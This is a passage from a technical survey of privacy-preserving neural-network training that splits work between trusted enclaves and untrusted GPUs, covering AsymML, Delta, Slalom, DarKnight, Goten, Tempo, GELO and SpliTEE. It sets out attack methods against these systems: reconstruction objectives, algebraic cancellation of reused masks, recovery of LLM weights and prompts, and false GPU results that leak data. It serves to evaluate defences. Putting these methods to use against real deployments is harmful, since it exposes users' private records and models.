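NegLS seemed to reduce the attack's success rate by almost seven-eighths, but most of this protection disappeared when the attacker changed the settings. The adapted attack on Trap-MID succeeded more often than the standard attack on a network with no defence. Only AT-AT was largely unaffected, but Smith and colleagues do not consider it practical because it deliberately makes the network easier to fool with tiny changes to its input.

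The measured success rate also depended on which independent classifier was used. For one network, the usual classifier recognised the right person in 43.0% of the reconstructions, while a second classifier, trained to rely more on visible features, did so in 90.1% of the same pictures. AsymML and Delta use the target network itself to judge the reconstructions, a practice that Zhang and colleagues had advised against in 2019. Because a reconstruction is optimised for the target network, that network can assign it to the right class even when it shows nothing recognisable.

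These experiments used large, detailed pictures of faces, with one person per class, so their success rates would not carry over to CIFAR-10. The attacks also had no access to residuals or gradients. Smith and colleagues' warning against "calling an optimization failure 'privacy'" still applies to AsymML and Delta, and AsymML's accuracy of 10.74% looks like such a failure.

Smith and colleagues also found that networks which resist small, deliberate changes to their input tend to leak more. A formula fitted to a few older defences predicted leakage fairly well for newer ones, with a pseudo-R² of 0.74 (1 is a perfect fit). Measuring this resistance in an AsymML network would roughly indicate how exposed it is without relying on any particular inversion attack, but it would not account for the residuals.

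### What a test against these systems would include

An adaptive attack takes account of how the defence works and uses everything the threat model allows. The published tests used only part of what the threat model allows.

| What the attacker has | AsymML inversion | Delta inversion | Delta membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pictures | Train the generator | Train the generator | Train the attack |
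| Labels | Direct the search | Direct the search | Not used |
| Residuals | First layer only | Stored bits | Only through the scores |
| Trained network | All of it | Residual model | Residual model's scores |
| Gradients with respect to layer outputs | Not used | Not used | Not used |
| Changes in the weights | Not used | Not used | Not used |

AsymML's separate gradient test used two kinds of gradient and the noisy residuals, but no image generator and no weight changes. An attacker could combine all of these sources. A picture that fits the residual but not the gradients must be wrong, so combining sources can rule out guesses that fit only some of them.

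For AsymML, the attacker could start by training the generator on pairs of public pictures and their noisy residuals:

$$\min_G\; \mathbb{E}_{x, z, Z}\, \lVert G(z, R(x) + Z) - x \rVert^2$$

R(x) is the residual of a public picture x, and Z is noise of the size that AsymML adds. Unlike the published objective, this one penalises a generator that ignores its input. The attacker would then search for the picture that best fits all the observations:

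$$\min_z\; \frac{m}{2\sigma^2} \lVert R(G(z)) - \bar{r} \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert \nabla_Y L' - \nabla_Y L \rVert^2 + \lambda_2\, E_W - \lambda_3\, D(G(z))$$

The first term compares the guess's residual with r̄, the average of m noisy copies the attacker collected during training, and counts for more as m grows. The second term compares the guess's output gradients, ∇_Y L′, with those that reached the GPU. E_W measures how badly the guess violates the equations derived from the weight changes, and the last term favours realistic pictures. The labels enter the objective through the gradients. Batch normalisation and the weight equations connect all the pictures in a batch, so the attacker would have to search for them together.

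This attack appears to be untested, and it might fail. To make a failure informative, the experimenter should first show that the attack works with the defence off. One way is to start with no noise and one picture per batch, then gradually raise the noise and batch size until the reconstructions fail. The point of failure would show how much protection each setting provides. At every step, the experimenter should also try several losses, learning rates and starting points, and check that the search has reached a low loss. In at least one version of the test, the public pictures should come from a different collection.

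The same approach would work for Delta, with one addition. The experimenter should test an attacker who can compute residuals for known pictures, for example because the data owner took the backbone from a public model. Such an attacker could compare a known picture with a stored record directly. If the attacker knows which stored record to check, starts with even odds, and the residual is at Delta's size limit C and spread over many entries, the best test is right with probability

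$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{C}{2\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\right)$$

where the factor √(2/π) accounts for keeping only one bit per entry. This gives 61% if Delta's noise follows the formula printed in its theorem, and 78% if the code uses the standard formula. Both are higher than the 52 and 55% in the published test, and this attacker doesn't need the residual model's scores.

The same calculation shows that with Delta's larger amount of noise, the correct match stands out by only about half a standard deviation. An attacker searching all 50,000 stored records for one picture would find thousands of wrong records that matched better by chance. Shuffling the records before they reach the GPU, and keeping the order secret, would therefore make this attack much harder with almost no overhead.

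## Masked data in place of residuals

AsymML and Delta send the GPU a residual of each picture that is meant to contain too little information for an attacker to use. Other systems divide the work the same way but disguise the data completely. The enclave combines the data with secret random numbers, called a mask, lets the GPU compute on the result, and then removes the mask's effect. A good mask leaves no information that an image generator could use to reconstruct the picture. Privacy then depends on whether the enclave keeps using new masks, who controls the other GPUs, and what unmasked data the GPU still receives.

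### Slalom's scheme for a linear layer

Slalom, which Tramèr and Boneh published in 2019, uses masks to run finished networks. Ng, Chow and colleagues, in *Goten*, a 2021 paper on training, summarise how it works. The enclave rounds the input x to whole numbers and calculates modulo a large prime q, which means that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by q. It draws a mask r whose entries are equally likely to be any number from 0 to q − 1, and sends x + r to the GPU. The GPU multiplies by the weights W, and the enclave subtracts the mask's share:

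$$W(x + r) - Wr = Wx$$

The enclave has calculated Wr before x arrives, so it only has to add and subtract while the user waits.

For example, let q be 101, W = (2, 4) and x = (3, 5), so the correct output is 26. With the mask (60, 99), the GPU receives (63, 3), because 5 + 99 = 104, or 3 modulo 101. It returns 2 × 63 + 4 × 3 = 138, or 37 modulo 101. The stored Wr is 516, or 11 modulo 101, and 37 − 11 = 26.

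An attacker who sees (63, 3) learns nothing about x. The input (7, 50) with the mask (56, 54) would have given the same result, and every other input has exactly one mask that would too. Cryptographers call this a one-time pad. Averaging weakens the Gaussian noise in AsymML, but it doesn't weaken a one-time pad, because a hundred freshly masked copies of one picture are a hundred lists of uniformly random numbers.

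But the enclave must use each mask only once. If it also masks the input (7, 1) with (60, 99), the GPU receives (67, 100). Subtracting the two masked inputs gives (4, 97), the difference between the originals, since 97 is −4 modulo 101. An attacker who knows one input can then calculate the other.

### Why training breaks the scheme

Suppose a training step changes W from (2, 4) to (3, 4). The correct output for x is now 29, and the GPU returns 100 for the same masked input. Subtracting the stored 11 gives 89, which is wrong by 60, the change in the first weight times the first entry of the mask. The enclave needs the new Wr, which is 71. But calculating Wr takes as many multiplications as calculating Wx, so the enclave could just calculate Wx directly. It can't send r to the GPU to calculate Wr either, because an attacker who has r can subtract it from the masked input to recover x.

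Ng and colleagues point out that Slalom doesn't reduce the enclave's total work, even for networks that are already trained. It only moves the work earlier, and once the masks run out, the enclave can't outsource anything until it has prepared more. Storing the stock of masks is also difficult because the SGX enclaves they used had about 90 megabytes of usable memory. Slalom also gives the GPU the weights, and it rounds with a fixed scale, which suits fixed weights better than weights and gradients whose range changes during training.

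To train with masks, a system must have untrusted GPUs calculate the mask's effect without revealing the mask to them. DarKnight and Goten do this by assuming that some of the GPUs never share the data they receive. Tempo replaces the one-time pad with a form of obfuscation that takes less computation.

### DarKnight mixes several inputs

Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram (2021), in *DarKnight*, combine K inputs with a random noise vector r to make K + 1 different mixtures, and send each mixture to a different GPU:

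$$\bar{x}^{(i)} = \alpha_{1,i}\,x^{(1)} + \dots + \alpha_{K,i}\,x^{(K)} + \alpha_{K+1,i}\,r$$

The enclave keeps the coefficients α secret and draws new ones for every group of inputs. Because the layer is linear, the GPUs' results combine the original inputs' outputs using the same coefficients, so the enclave can separate those outputs by inverting the coefficient matrix.

The enclave no longer needs Wr in advance, as an example with single numbers shows. If the inputs are 3 and 5, the noise is 40 and the weight is 2, three GPUs receive 3 + 5 + 40 = 48, 3 + 2 × 5 + 40 = 53 and 2 × 3 + 5 + 40 = 51, and return 96, 106 and 102. The enclave subtracts 96 from the other two and gets 10 and 6, the correct outputs for 5 and 3. The subtraction cancels the 80 that the noise added to each result, so the enclave never has to calculate it.

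DarKnight works modulo a prime of about 33 million, so a single mixture looks uniformly random. Two GPUs that compare their mixtures can cancel the noise, as 53 − 48 = 5 shows. The secret coefficients make this harder, but they are no substitute for the missing noise. To tolerate M colluding GPUs, DarKnight uses M noise vectors, which takes K + M GPUs, and adds one more to check the results. With K′ GPUs in total, the condition is

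$$K + M + 1 \le K'$$

M is the number of GPUs that pool their data, so M = 1 means that no GPUs share data. Hashemi and colleagues found that groups of four inputs were fastest to combine into one weight update. Protecting such a group against two colluding GPUs would take seven GPUs. Their speed tests used two inputs and three GPUs, a setup that does not protect the inputs if any two of the GPUs collude.

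Any M GPUs must also receive independent combinations of the noise. Hashemi and colleagues argue that a full-rank matrix of noise coefficients ensures this, but two GPUs could receive identical noise even when the matrix has full rank. Random coefficients modulo such a large prime almost never cause this problem, and an implementation could check for it.

An earlier version, *Privacy and Integrity Preserving Training Using Trusted Hardware* (2021), masked the data with Gaussian noise in ordinary decimal arithmetic, using a variance hundreds of millions of times that of the data. Hashemi and colleagues proved that a GPU learns at most 0.00000005 units of information about each number, and called this perfect privacy because it is below the rounding error. But the bound covers only one number in one batch. Summed over the roughly 150,000 numbers in an ImageNet picture and 100 passes over the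 data, it comes to about one bit, which is far too little to reconstruct the picture. The leak still grows with training, a problem the later version avoids.

Training with DarKnight was 2.2 to 8 times faster than training in the enclave alone, depending on the network. Training on three unprotected GPUs was another 24 to 41 times faster.

### Goten needs servers that do not collude

Goten also hides the weights. It uses three servers with GPUs, two of which also have enclaves. To multiply an input a by a weight b, Goten has the third server draw random numbers u and v and send the product z = uv to both enclaves. The enclaves can generate the same u and v from shared random seeds. They calculate e = a − u and f = b − v, and split a and b into two random shares each that add up to the original. They then give the GPU on each enclave server one share of a, one share of b, and both e and f.

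For example, let a = 3, b = 7, u = 10 and v = 4, so z = 40, e = −7 and f = 3. One GPU gets 20 and 1 as its shares of a and b, and returns 20 × 3 + (−7) × 1 = 53. The other gets −17 and 6, and returns −17 × 3 + (−7) × 6 − (−7) × 3 = −72. Adding z to the two results gives 40 + 53 − 72 = 21, which is 3 × 7. Goten does the same with whole arrays modulo a prime, including for the multiplications in the backward pass, so the gradients are masked too.

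An attacker who controls one GPU sees only random numbers, but controlling any two is enough to recover everything. The first two GPUs can add their shares (20 − 17 = 3), and the third can add its u to the e of either of the others (10 − 7 = 3). Ng and colleagues suggest that competing cloud companies or well-known institutions could run the servers. The enclaves can replace the third server by preparing u, v and z themselves. This roughly doubles the running time, and the other two servers still mustn't collude.

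On VGG-11, Goten trained 6.84 times faster than Ng and colleagues' enclave-only system. It reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 within 40 hours. Unlike the enclave-only system, Goten didn't reach 90% in 200 passes, probably because it rounds the numbers in its multiplications to about 8 bits.

### Tempo disguises the matrices

Xu and Fang (2024), in *Tempo*, assume that one cloud provider controls all the GPUs and wants the model as well as the data. Their enclave shuffles the rows and columns of each matrix and multiplies them by secret numbers. If E₁, E₂ and E₃ stand for these secret operations, the GPU multiplies

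$$A' = E_1 A E_2^{-1}, \qquad B' = E_2 B E_3^{-1}, \qquad A'B' = E_1 (AB) E_3^{-1}$$

E₂ cancels out, and the enclave undoes E₁ and E₃. The enclave applies the same method to the gradients and updates the weights itself. Training ResNet-50 was 3.4 times faster with one GPU, and 4.9 times faster with two, than in the enclave alone.

This disguise is much weaker than a one-time pad. Xu and Fang argue that trying every possible key would take far too long, but this rules out only brute-force attacks. A newspaper cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, yet people solve it by hand because each substitute appears as often as the letter it replaces.

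Tempo's disguise also preserves patterns. All the multipliers are positive, so zeros stay zero and negative numbers stay negative. Some ratios also stay the same. For example, if a matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), multiplying the rows by 2 and 5 and dividing the second column by 4 gives (2, 1) and (15, 5). The product of one diagonal divided by the product of the other is two thirds both before (4/6) and after (10/15). Swapping the rows would only invert the ratio. Xu and Fang give the example of a company that fine-tunes a pretrained model. If that model is public, an attacker could compare such ratios in the disguised and public weights to undo the shuffling. The same keys can be used for every batch of a layer for a whole pass, which gives the attacker plenty of data under each key.

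Xu and Fang ran only one attack, which tried to copy the model. A copy that started from the disguised weights reached 25.91% accuracy, compared with 30.23% for a copy that started from random weights and 90.37% for the original. The attack didn't try to undo the disguise, and Xu and Fang didn't test whether anyone could recover the training pictures.

| System | What one GPU sees | What colluding GPUs see | Weights hidden? | Gradients hidden? |
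|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom (no training) | Inputs under a one-time mask | Nothing more, if every mask is fresh | No | Not applicable |
| DarKnight | One random-looking mixture per group | Nothing more from the mixtures of up to M GPUs; beyond that, the noise cancels | No | No |
| Goten | Random shares and masked values | Any two recover everything | From a single server | From a single server |
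| Tempo | Disguised matrices | More parts of the same disguised matrices | Disguised | Disguised |

### From reconstruction to algebra

When the GPU receives a residual, an attacker looks for the most plausible picture that fits it. This doesn't work when the data is masked with a one-time pad, because every picture fits equally well. The attacker instead looks for a way to cancel the mask, and may recover the data exactly if they find one.

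In DarKnight, Hashemi and colleagues send each GPU the unmasked output gradients of all the inputs in a group, arguing that the formula for these gradients doesn't contain the input. AsymML makes a similar argument, which has the same weakness. If the GPUs also handle the last layer, the gradient they receive there reveals the labels, as it does in Delta.

The GPUs also receive the weight gradient for the whole batch so that they can update the weights. An attacker can combine this gradient with the output gradients to get essentially the same linear equations about the inputs as in AsymML, with no GPU's share to subtract first and no need for GPUs to collude.

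Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that weight gradients can leak inputs, but treat this as a side channel outside their threat model and recommend large batches. With the usual VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 and a batch of 128, the weight gradients in the last block still give 4,608 equations for the 512 unknown values of each input channel. In the fourth block, they give 4,608 equations for 2,048 unknowns. Large batches protect the early layers much better. Nobody seems to have tested this attack on DarKnight, and it would face the same obstacles as the one on AsymML.

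If one operator controls all the GPUs, repeated passes over the data weaken the masking further. DarKnight's prototype used GPUs in a single server, although Hashemi and colleagues suggest renting them in different regions or from different companies. With two inputs per group, this operator has three mixtures of two pictures and one noise vector, and can compute any linear combination of those mixtures. On the next pass, the enclave will usually group each picture with a different partner and new noise. The operator can then use ordinary linear algebra to find the picture, because it is all that the old and new mixtures have in common.

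The operator would recover the picture up to an unknown multiplier, and could try all 33 million possible multipliers to see which gives normal pixel values. Neither the secret coefficients nor the fresh noise would prevent this. Data augmentation would delay the attack, but the operator needs to see the same version of a picture only twice. This attack also appears to be untested. It would not contradict DarKnight's published privacy guarantee, which does not cover collusion among all GPUs.

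### Masks built from a fixed basis

Three studies from 2026 examine newer ways to mask data during inference, where the weights stay the same and each input normally passes through the network once.

Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) studied a popular shortcut in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*. Calculating Wr for every new mask r is too slow for a large language model, so the enclave prepares a small set of secret vectors m₁ to m_K and their products with W. To make a mask, it adds up these vectors with fresh random coefficients, then adds up the stored products with the same coefficients to get Wr. The masks look new each time, but they all lie in the K-dimensional space that the fixed vectors span.

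The flaw is easiest to see with a single secret vector, (1, 2, 3). If the enclave masks the input (5, 1, 4) twice, adding 7 times the vector and then 9 times the vector, the GPU receives (12, 15, 25) and (14, 19, 31). Their difference, (2, 4, 6), is a multiple of the secret vector and so reveals its direction. The attacker can then form combinations in which the mask cancels. For example, twice the first entry minus the second is 24 − 15 = 9, the same as for the unmasked input, 2 × 5 − 1. Only one of the three dimensions stays hidden. With ten secret vectors and 4,096 numbers per input, 4,086 dimensions would be exposed.

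Saini and colleagues used the general form of this weakness to steal protected models rather than user data. They recovered the secrets of one layer of the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 in about six minutes, and reported that the attack scales to models with 405 billion parameters. A similar attack defeats some systems' checks on the GPU's results. Slalom avoids the problem as long as every mask is fully random and used only once.

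The shortcut would be even more attractive in training, because after each weight update an enclave with ten secret vectors would have to recalculate only ten products, instead of one for every picture in the batch. But training also makes the attack easier, because without augmentation the first layer receives the same picture on every pass. An attacker can subtract two masked copies of that picture and be left with only the masks, as in the example. Ten such differences would usually be enough to reveal the whole space.

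### GELO mixes each batch with a fresh matrix

Belikov and Fedotov (2026), in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, aim to keep users' prompts private on GPUs without enclave features. The activations of a batch form a matrix H with one row per token (a word or part of a word). A trusted device draws a secret invertible matrix A for each batch, sends U = AH, and multiplies the result by the inverse of A:

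$$A^{-1}(AHW) = HW$$

The untrusted GPU sees U, W, their product and the batch size. The attacker also knows the model but doesn't tamper with anything.

If A only rotates the data, which is fast and numerically stable, UᵀU equals HᵀH, so an attacker who sees U can compute exactly how the features vary together across the batch. Belikov and Fedotov suggest using a more general matrix or adding about 5% of random "shield" rows with large values.

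Blind source separation, one of several attacks tested, tries to undo an unknown mixture using only the statistics of its parts. With weak shielding and batches of at least 256 rows, the best 5% of recovered rows had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 or more to the true ones, where 1 means the same direction. Rows ten times the usual length reduced this similarity to below 0.28.

Another attack used a transformer to detect which texts were in a batch. It assigned 82% of its probability to the right texts when shielding was weak, compared with 6% by chance. A stronger setting cut this to 7%, but at that same setting the figure was 54% when the attacker represented the candidate texts with a different language model. A transformer trained to recover individual tokens did little better than chance on varied mixtures, but reached 41% on batches of four 64-token texts, even with moderate shielding.

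Knowing some of the rows helped little. The similarity for the best 5% of the unknown rows was 0.34 with no known rows, about 0.2 with 100 and up to 0.41 with 240. Because 0.34 is far below the blind attack's 0.97, this test may not show how much known rows would help a stronger attack. An attacker who knew every row could calculate A directly, but would have nothing left to learn about that batch.

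The ability to guess hidden rows is a more dangerous kind of prior knowledge. Mixing rows with an invertible matrix doesn't change which vectors can be formed by scaling and adding them. Suppose the hidden rows are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), and the enclave sends the mixtures (2, 1, 5) and (1, 1, 3). In both mixtures, the third number is twice the first plus the second. The hidden rows must follow the same rule, so the attacker can use it to test guesses such as (1, 0, 2), which passes, and (1, 1, 1), which fails.

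Belikov and Fedotov used Llama 2 7B, where each row has 4,096 numbers, so the rows for a batch of 256 tokens span only a small part of the 4,096-dimensional space. An attacker could run every possible first token through the public model, keep those whose activations pass the test, and extend them one token at a time. Shield rows would make the test only slightly less strict.

DAGER, the attack on language-model gradients, checks tokens in a similar way. Belikov and Fedotov did not include this attack in their tests, and they say they offer no cryptographic proof. Rounding errors might make the attack less reliable, particularly because the activations lie close to a much smaller space of about 120 dimensions. It would fail on batches of more than about 4,096 rows.

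They also argue that collecting many batches doesn't help the attacker, because each batch has its own matrix. This assumes the batches contain independent data, which isn't true in training. If two batches from different passes share one picture, the only combinations the two batches have in common are multiples of that picture, and the attacker can extract it just as from DarKnight's mixtures. Here a single GPU would be enough for the attack.

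### SpliTEE adds noise and removes it again

*SpliTEE* follows Slalom but replaces the one-time pad with Gaussian noise η. The enclave sends x + η to the GPU and subtracts a precomputed Wη from the result. Unlike AsymML's noise, this noise doesn't remain in the result, so it can be much larger without reducing the model's accuracy. Very large noise still causes rounding errors that the subtraction can't remove, which limits how small ε can be. The system can use ordinary floating-point arithmetic. It ran nearly twice as fast as inference inside an Intel TDX enclave.

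In the published attack, the GPU's operator trains a language model to reconstruct prompts from the inputs that reach the GPU. The model was almost 80% accurate when those inputs had no noise, but on noisy inputs it did no better than guessing tokens that unrelated prompts tend to share, even when its training examples had the same kind of noise.

The formal guarantee is weaker than this result suggests. In the version of differential privacy that *SpliTEE* uses, the ε values of separate releases combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the enclave sent each token of a 100-token prompt once, the total would be 10ε. But the enclave sends noisy data for several operations in every layer. With three such inputs in each of 28 layers, the total would be about 92ε. *SpliTEE* acknowledges that a full account should include all of these releases, but that would require overwhelming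 noise, so the paper relies on the failed reconstruction instead.

An attacker who knows the exact activations of one token can work out the noise added to it, but this doesn't help with other tokens as long as noise is never reused. An attacker with a good guess at the whole prompt is more of a concern, because they can calculate what each layer should have sent and add up the evidence from all the layers.

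Repeated passes in training would add more releases. Over 200 passes, ε for a record's first-layer input would grow about 14-fold. Each weight update would also make the stored Wη useless, as in Slalom.

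## GPUs that return false results and enclaves that leak

AsymML and Delta both assume that nobody can read the enclave, and both were tested against attackers who do not alter the GPU's results. An operator who returns false results can influence what the enclave does next, including what it sends out, and one who can observe the enclave may not need the GPU's data.

### How false results can expose data

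Split learning, in which a client runs a network's first layers on private data and a server runs the rest, shows how a dishonest party can turn false results into a privacy attack. In *Unleashing the Tiger* (2020), a malicious server returns gradients for a different goal. It first trains an encoder and a decoder on public pictures, so that the decoder can turn the encoder's output back into a picture. It then trains a discriminator D to tell the encoder's outputs from the client's, and sends the client gradients of

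$$L = \log\left(1 - D(f(x))\right)$$

where f is the client's part of the network and x a private picture. The client believes it is training a classifier, but its layers learn to imitate the server's encoder. The decoder can then reconstruct the private pictures from the client's outputs. The attack works equally well if the client keeps the labels and the final layers, and it also applies to Splitfed, which combines split and federated learning.

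According to *SplitGuard* (2021), a server cannot launch this attack without public data similar to the client's. Differential privacy in the client's optimiser is a poor defence. Gawron and Stubbings (2022), in *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks against Differentially Private Split Learning*, still reconstructed private data with low error at every ε they tried. Noise in the optimiser limits how much one record can change the weights, but it does not limit what is in the output that the client sends the server for each record.

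In AsymML, the enclave keeps only the strongest patterns in each layer's input and sends the rest to the GPU. The GPU's results affect how the enclave splits the next layer's input, so an operator who adds strong false patterns to a result could make the enclave keep those and send the real activation to the GPU.

In the earlier example, the channels (10, 8, 6, 4) and (5, 4, 3, 2.4) left a residual of 0.4 in a single position. If they were the merged output of one layer and the GPU added 1,000 to the first value of the first channel, the strongest pattern would be almost entirely this false value. If the enclave kept one pattern, the second channel's residual would be roughly (0, 4, 3, 2.4), which is most of that channel's real data. Niu and colleagues chose AsymML's noise for residuals whose norm is at most 5% of the input's, so it would do little to hide a residual like this.

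This attack appears to be untested. Batch normalisation would weaken it, because it rescales each channel, so a large spike would shrink the other values in its channel. The attacker could respond with weaker false patterns, or change the weights directly, since PyTorch updates them outside the enclave. Clipping the residuals, as Delta does, would limit their size again. AsymML's first layer is safe from this manipulation because the enclave decomposes the picture before the GPU computes anything.

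A GPU that returns false results can change the gradient of Delta's private main model, because the GPU's logits enter that gradient. It cannot change the residuals, which the private side stores before the GPU takes part. In the earlier example with private logits (2, 0) and public logits (0.5, 0), the gradient for the correct class was −0.076. If the GPU returned (−10, 0) instead, the gradient would be −0.9997, about 13 times as large. By doing this for one picture on every pass, the GPU's operator could make the main model fit that picture much more closely. Anyone who can query the finished model might then find it easier to tell that the picture was in the training set.

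### Checking a matrix product

An enclave can check a GPU's matrix multiplication without repeating it. The method is Freivalds' algorithm, which *Maverick* (2026), a system for private and verifiable inference, describes as follows. The GPU claims that C is the product of A and B. The enclave draws a random vector r and tests whether

$$(r^{\top}A)\,B = r^{\top}C$$

For example, let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 51 \end{pmatrix}$$

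The last entry of C should be 50. With r = (2, 5), the enclave computes rᵀA = (17, 24) and multiplies it by B to get (253, 294). Multiplying rᵀ by the GPU's answer gives (253, 299) instead, so the enclave detects the error.

For square matrices with 1,000 rows, the check takes about 3 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the full product. If the matrix entries are whole numbers modulo a prime q, a wrong answer passes with probability at most 1/q. If the random numbers come from a smaller range, the enclave can repeat the check to reduce the chance of missing an error. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (2022) gives a probability below 2⁻ᵏ that a wrong answer passes k repetitions.

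The GPU must commit to its answer before the enclave draws the secret vector r. An attacker who knew r was (2, 5) could add 5 to the top entry of a column and subtract 2 from the bottom one. The errors would cancel, because 2 × 5 − 5 × 2 = 0. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) therefore freezes the GPU's claimed product before drawing r.

The check saves no work when B is a single vector, because computing rᵀA alone takes as much work as the original product. It does save work when B is a batch, and for convolutions it saves work even with one image. The preprint *Slalom* (2018) combines a convolution's output channels using random weights s and compares the result with the output of a convolution that has only one output channel. For a layer with 512 output channels, this takes roughly 1/512 of the original multiplications. Slalom can also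 prepare part of the check in advance, because the model's weights don't change during inference. In training, the enclave would have to repeat that part after every update, but this takes little work compared with a convolution over a whole batch.

Freivalds' algorithm works only for linear operations, where combining the outputs gives the same result as combining the inputs first, so it cannot check ReLU. In AsymML, the GPU computes only convolutions and their gradients, and the enclave handles every ReLU. The enclave could therefore check everything the GPU returns, although it would have to tolerate small rounding errors because AsymML does not use whole numbers. Delta's GPU runs an entire network, including its ReLUs. The private side could check that network this way only if the GPU sent it every layer's output, and Delta would then lose the advantage of crossing the boundary only once.

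### When the trainer is the adversary

Ge and colleagues use an enclave and an untrusted GPU for nearly the opposite purpose. Their attacker is the company that trains the model and already has its users' records. The enclave must ensure that the finished model contains the privacy noise the company promised a regulator.

At each step, the GPU computes the clipped gradients of DP-SGD and submits their average to the enclave. A correctly computed average cannot be longer than the clipping bound C, so the enclave rejects any that exceeds C by more than a tiny rounding allowance. With probability p, the enclave then recomputes the average itself.

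After the GPU submits its gradient, the enclave also releases a random seed, which both sides use to generate the same noise and update their own copies of the model. The company does not have the seed until then, so it cannot choose a gradient that cancels the noise. The recomputation runs in the background, and the enclave certifies the model only if every check passes.

A dishonest company could train a second model without noise and submit forged gradients that push the certified model towards the second. Ge and colleagues tried three versions of this attack at ε = 2 and placed the forged steps where they expected the most effect. With 50 forged steps, the model improved by less than one point on every task except one, where it gained about 2.3 points. Two membership inference attacks on Purchase and CIFAR-10 showed no measurable additional leakage.

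Ge and colleagues therefore tolerate fewer than 50 malicious steps and aim to catch companies that forge more. The probability of detecting M forged steps is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^M$$

The table applies this formula to 50 forged steps. The slowdowns are relative to ordinary DP training on one GPU.

| Task | Steps checked | Slowdown | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 10% | 4.4–14.9% | 99.5% |
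| Language models | 15% | 11.7–30.2% | 99.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2% | 13.0% | 64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 30.6% | 92% |

Checks are much more expensive for CIFAR-10 because the enclave falls further behind the GPU on that task.

The threshold of 50 comes from experiments with particular attacks, and the right value depends on the task and ε. On CIFAR-10, 120 forged steps had little effect at ε = 2 or 4, but at ε = 8 they raised accuracy from 72.2% to 85.4%. The worst-case bound on privacy is far weaker than the experiments suggest. If the company forges M of T steps and the dataset has N records, ε grows by a factor of about

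$$\frac{\varepsilon'}{\varepsilon} \approx \sqrt{1 + \frac{M}{T}\left(4N^2 - 1\right)}$$

For 50,000 records and 1% of the steps, this factor is about 10,000, which leaves no useful guarantee. It is so large because a forged gradient can depend entirely on one person. For example, it could point in one direction if that person is in the dataset and in the opposite direction if not. Ge and colleagues argue that a company seeking a more accurate model has no reason to forge gradients this way. That is plausible for most companies, but it doesn't cover a company that wants to leak a particular user's data through the released model.

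### Rounding errors as a hiding place

The GPU and the enclave get slightly different gradients even when nobody is cheating, because they use different software and add numbers in a different order. The enclave must tolerate some difference, and a dishonest company can hide small manipulations within that tolerance. A fixed limit works badly because most honest differences are tiny but a few are more than ten times larger. A strict limit would stop honest runs, and a loose one would let an attacker make larger manipulations at every step.

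To handle this, Ge and colleagues have the enclave add small differences in checked steps to a running total and stop the training when the total exceeds a fixed budget. If a difference is larger, the enclave recomputes the step in 64-bit arithmetic. It rejects the step if the difference is still too large, and otherwise adds the step to a separate count of doubtful steps, which also has a limit. Training on CIFAR-10 doesn't produce rare large differences, so the 64-bit stage is unnecessary there.

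The company does not know which steps the enclave will check, so these limits also restrict what it can do on unchecked steps. With 10% of steps checked, the total hidden manipulation in a certified run stays below 9.5C for GPT-2, 5.5C for RoBERTa and 2.5C for CIFAR-10, where a forged gradient of full length counts as C. There is a 5% chance that manipulation above these totals goes undetected. The GPT-2 total equals about nine or ten fully forged steps. The limits depend on the hardware and software, so a new type of GPU requires a new calibration.

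### Detecting fraud and preventing leaks

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that runs the checks afterwards. It is for clients who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model whose weights the provider keeps secret. The provider divides the training into blocks of a few layers and steps, and gives the client cryptographic hashes of the values at the edges of each block. Later, the client chooses blocks at random and an enclave recomputes them.

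If the provider has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking ten gives a 65% chance of finding at least one. Recording the hashes slowed training by 11 to 83%, depending on the model and block size. The same method can check a finished model's answers. But in 16-bit arithmetic, normal rounding errors can be as large as the changes an attacker would need to make, so Jin and colleagues recommend at least 32-bit arithmetic for this use.

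| System | Attacker | Training data on the GPU | What the enclave is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AsymML and Delta | Whoever controls the GPU | Noisy residuals | Hiding the records |
| Ge and colleagues | The company that trains the model | Complete records | Enforcing the promised privacy noise |
| AFTUNE | The cloud provider | Complete records | Checking that the training was correct |

AsymML would need to check each GPU result before using it. If a GPU operator returns a false result that causes the enclave to send out a revealing residual, the enclave cannot take it back. Detecting a false result later is often enough against fraud, because a regulator or client can reject the model, but it would not undo this leak. Random checks of 10% of the results would miss a single false result 90% of the time, so Freivalds' algorithm is a better fit than random recomputation.

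### What memory accesses reveal

An enclave encrypts its memory, but an attacker who controls the operating system may still see which parts of memory the program uses. If the program's memory accesses depend on private data, they reveal something about that data.

In one version of the Torch library, for example, the ReLU code took different paths for positive and negative inputs. *Privado* (2018) found that an attacker who watched only the ReLU layers could predict the label of an encrypted picture. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) found this leak in the ReLU of a small TensorFlow library running in SGX, but only when the developer compiled the code without optimisation. The same library's exponential, sigmoid and softmax functions leaked in every configuration tested.

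AsymML's enclave applies ReLU after every convolution, and it is unclear from the published description whether its code avoids such patterns. In networks without batch normalisation, the output gradients already reveal most of the same information. A leak would matter more in Delta, which never sends its main model's gradients to the GPU. There, a leak from the ReLU code could reveal information about the main activations that the attacker would not otherwise get.

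The problem is more serious if the program chooses which weights to use based on the input. *TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that sort texts or products into tens or hundreds of thousands of categories. Computing every output neuron for every record would take too long, so these networks hash the layer's input to select a small set of neurons. Similar inputs tend to select the same neurons, so an attacker who sees which neurons the enclave fetches learns about the record.

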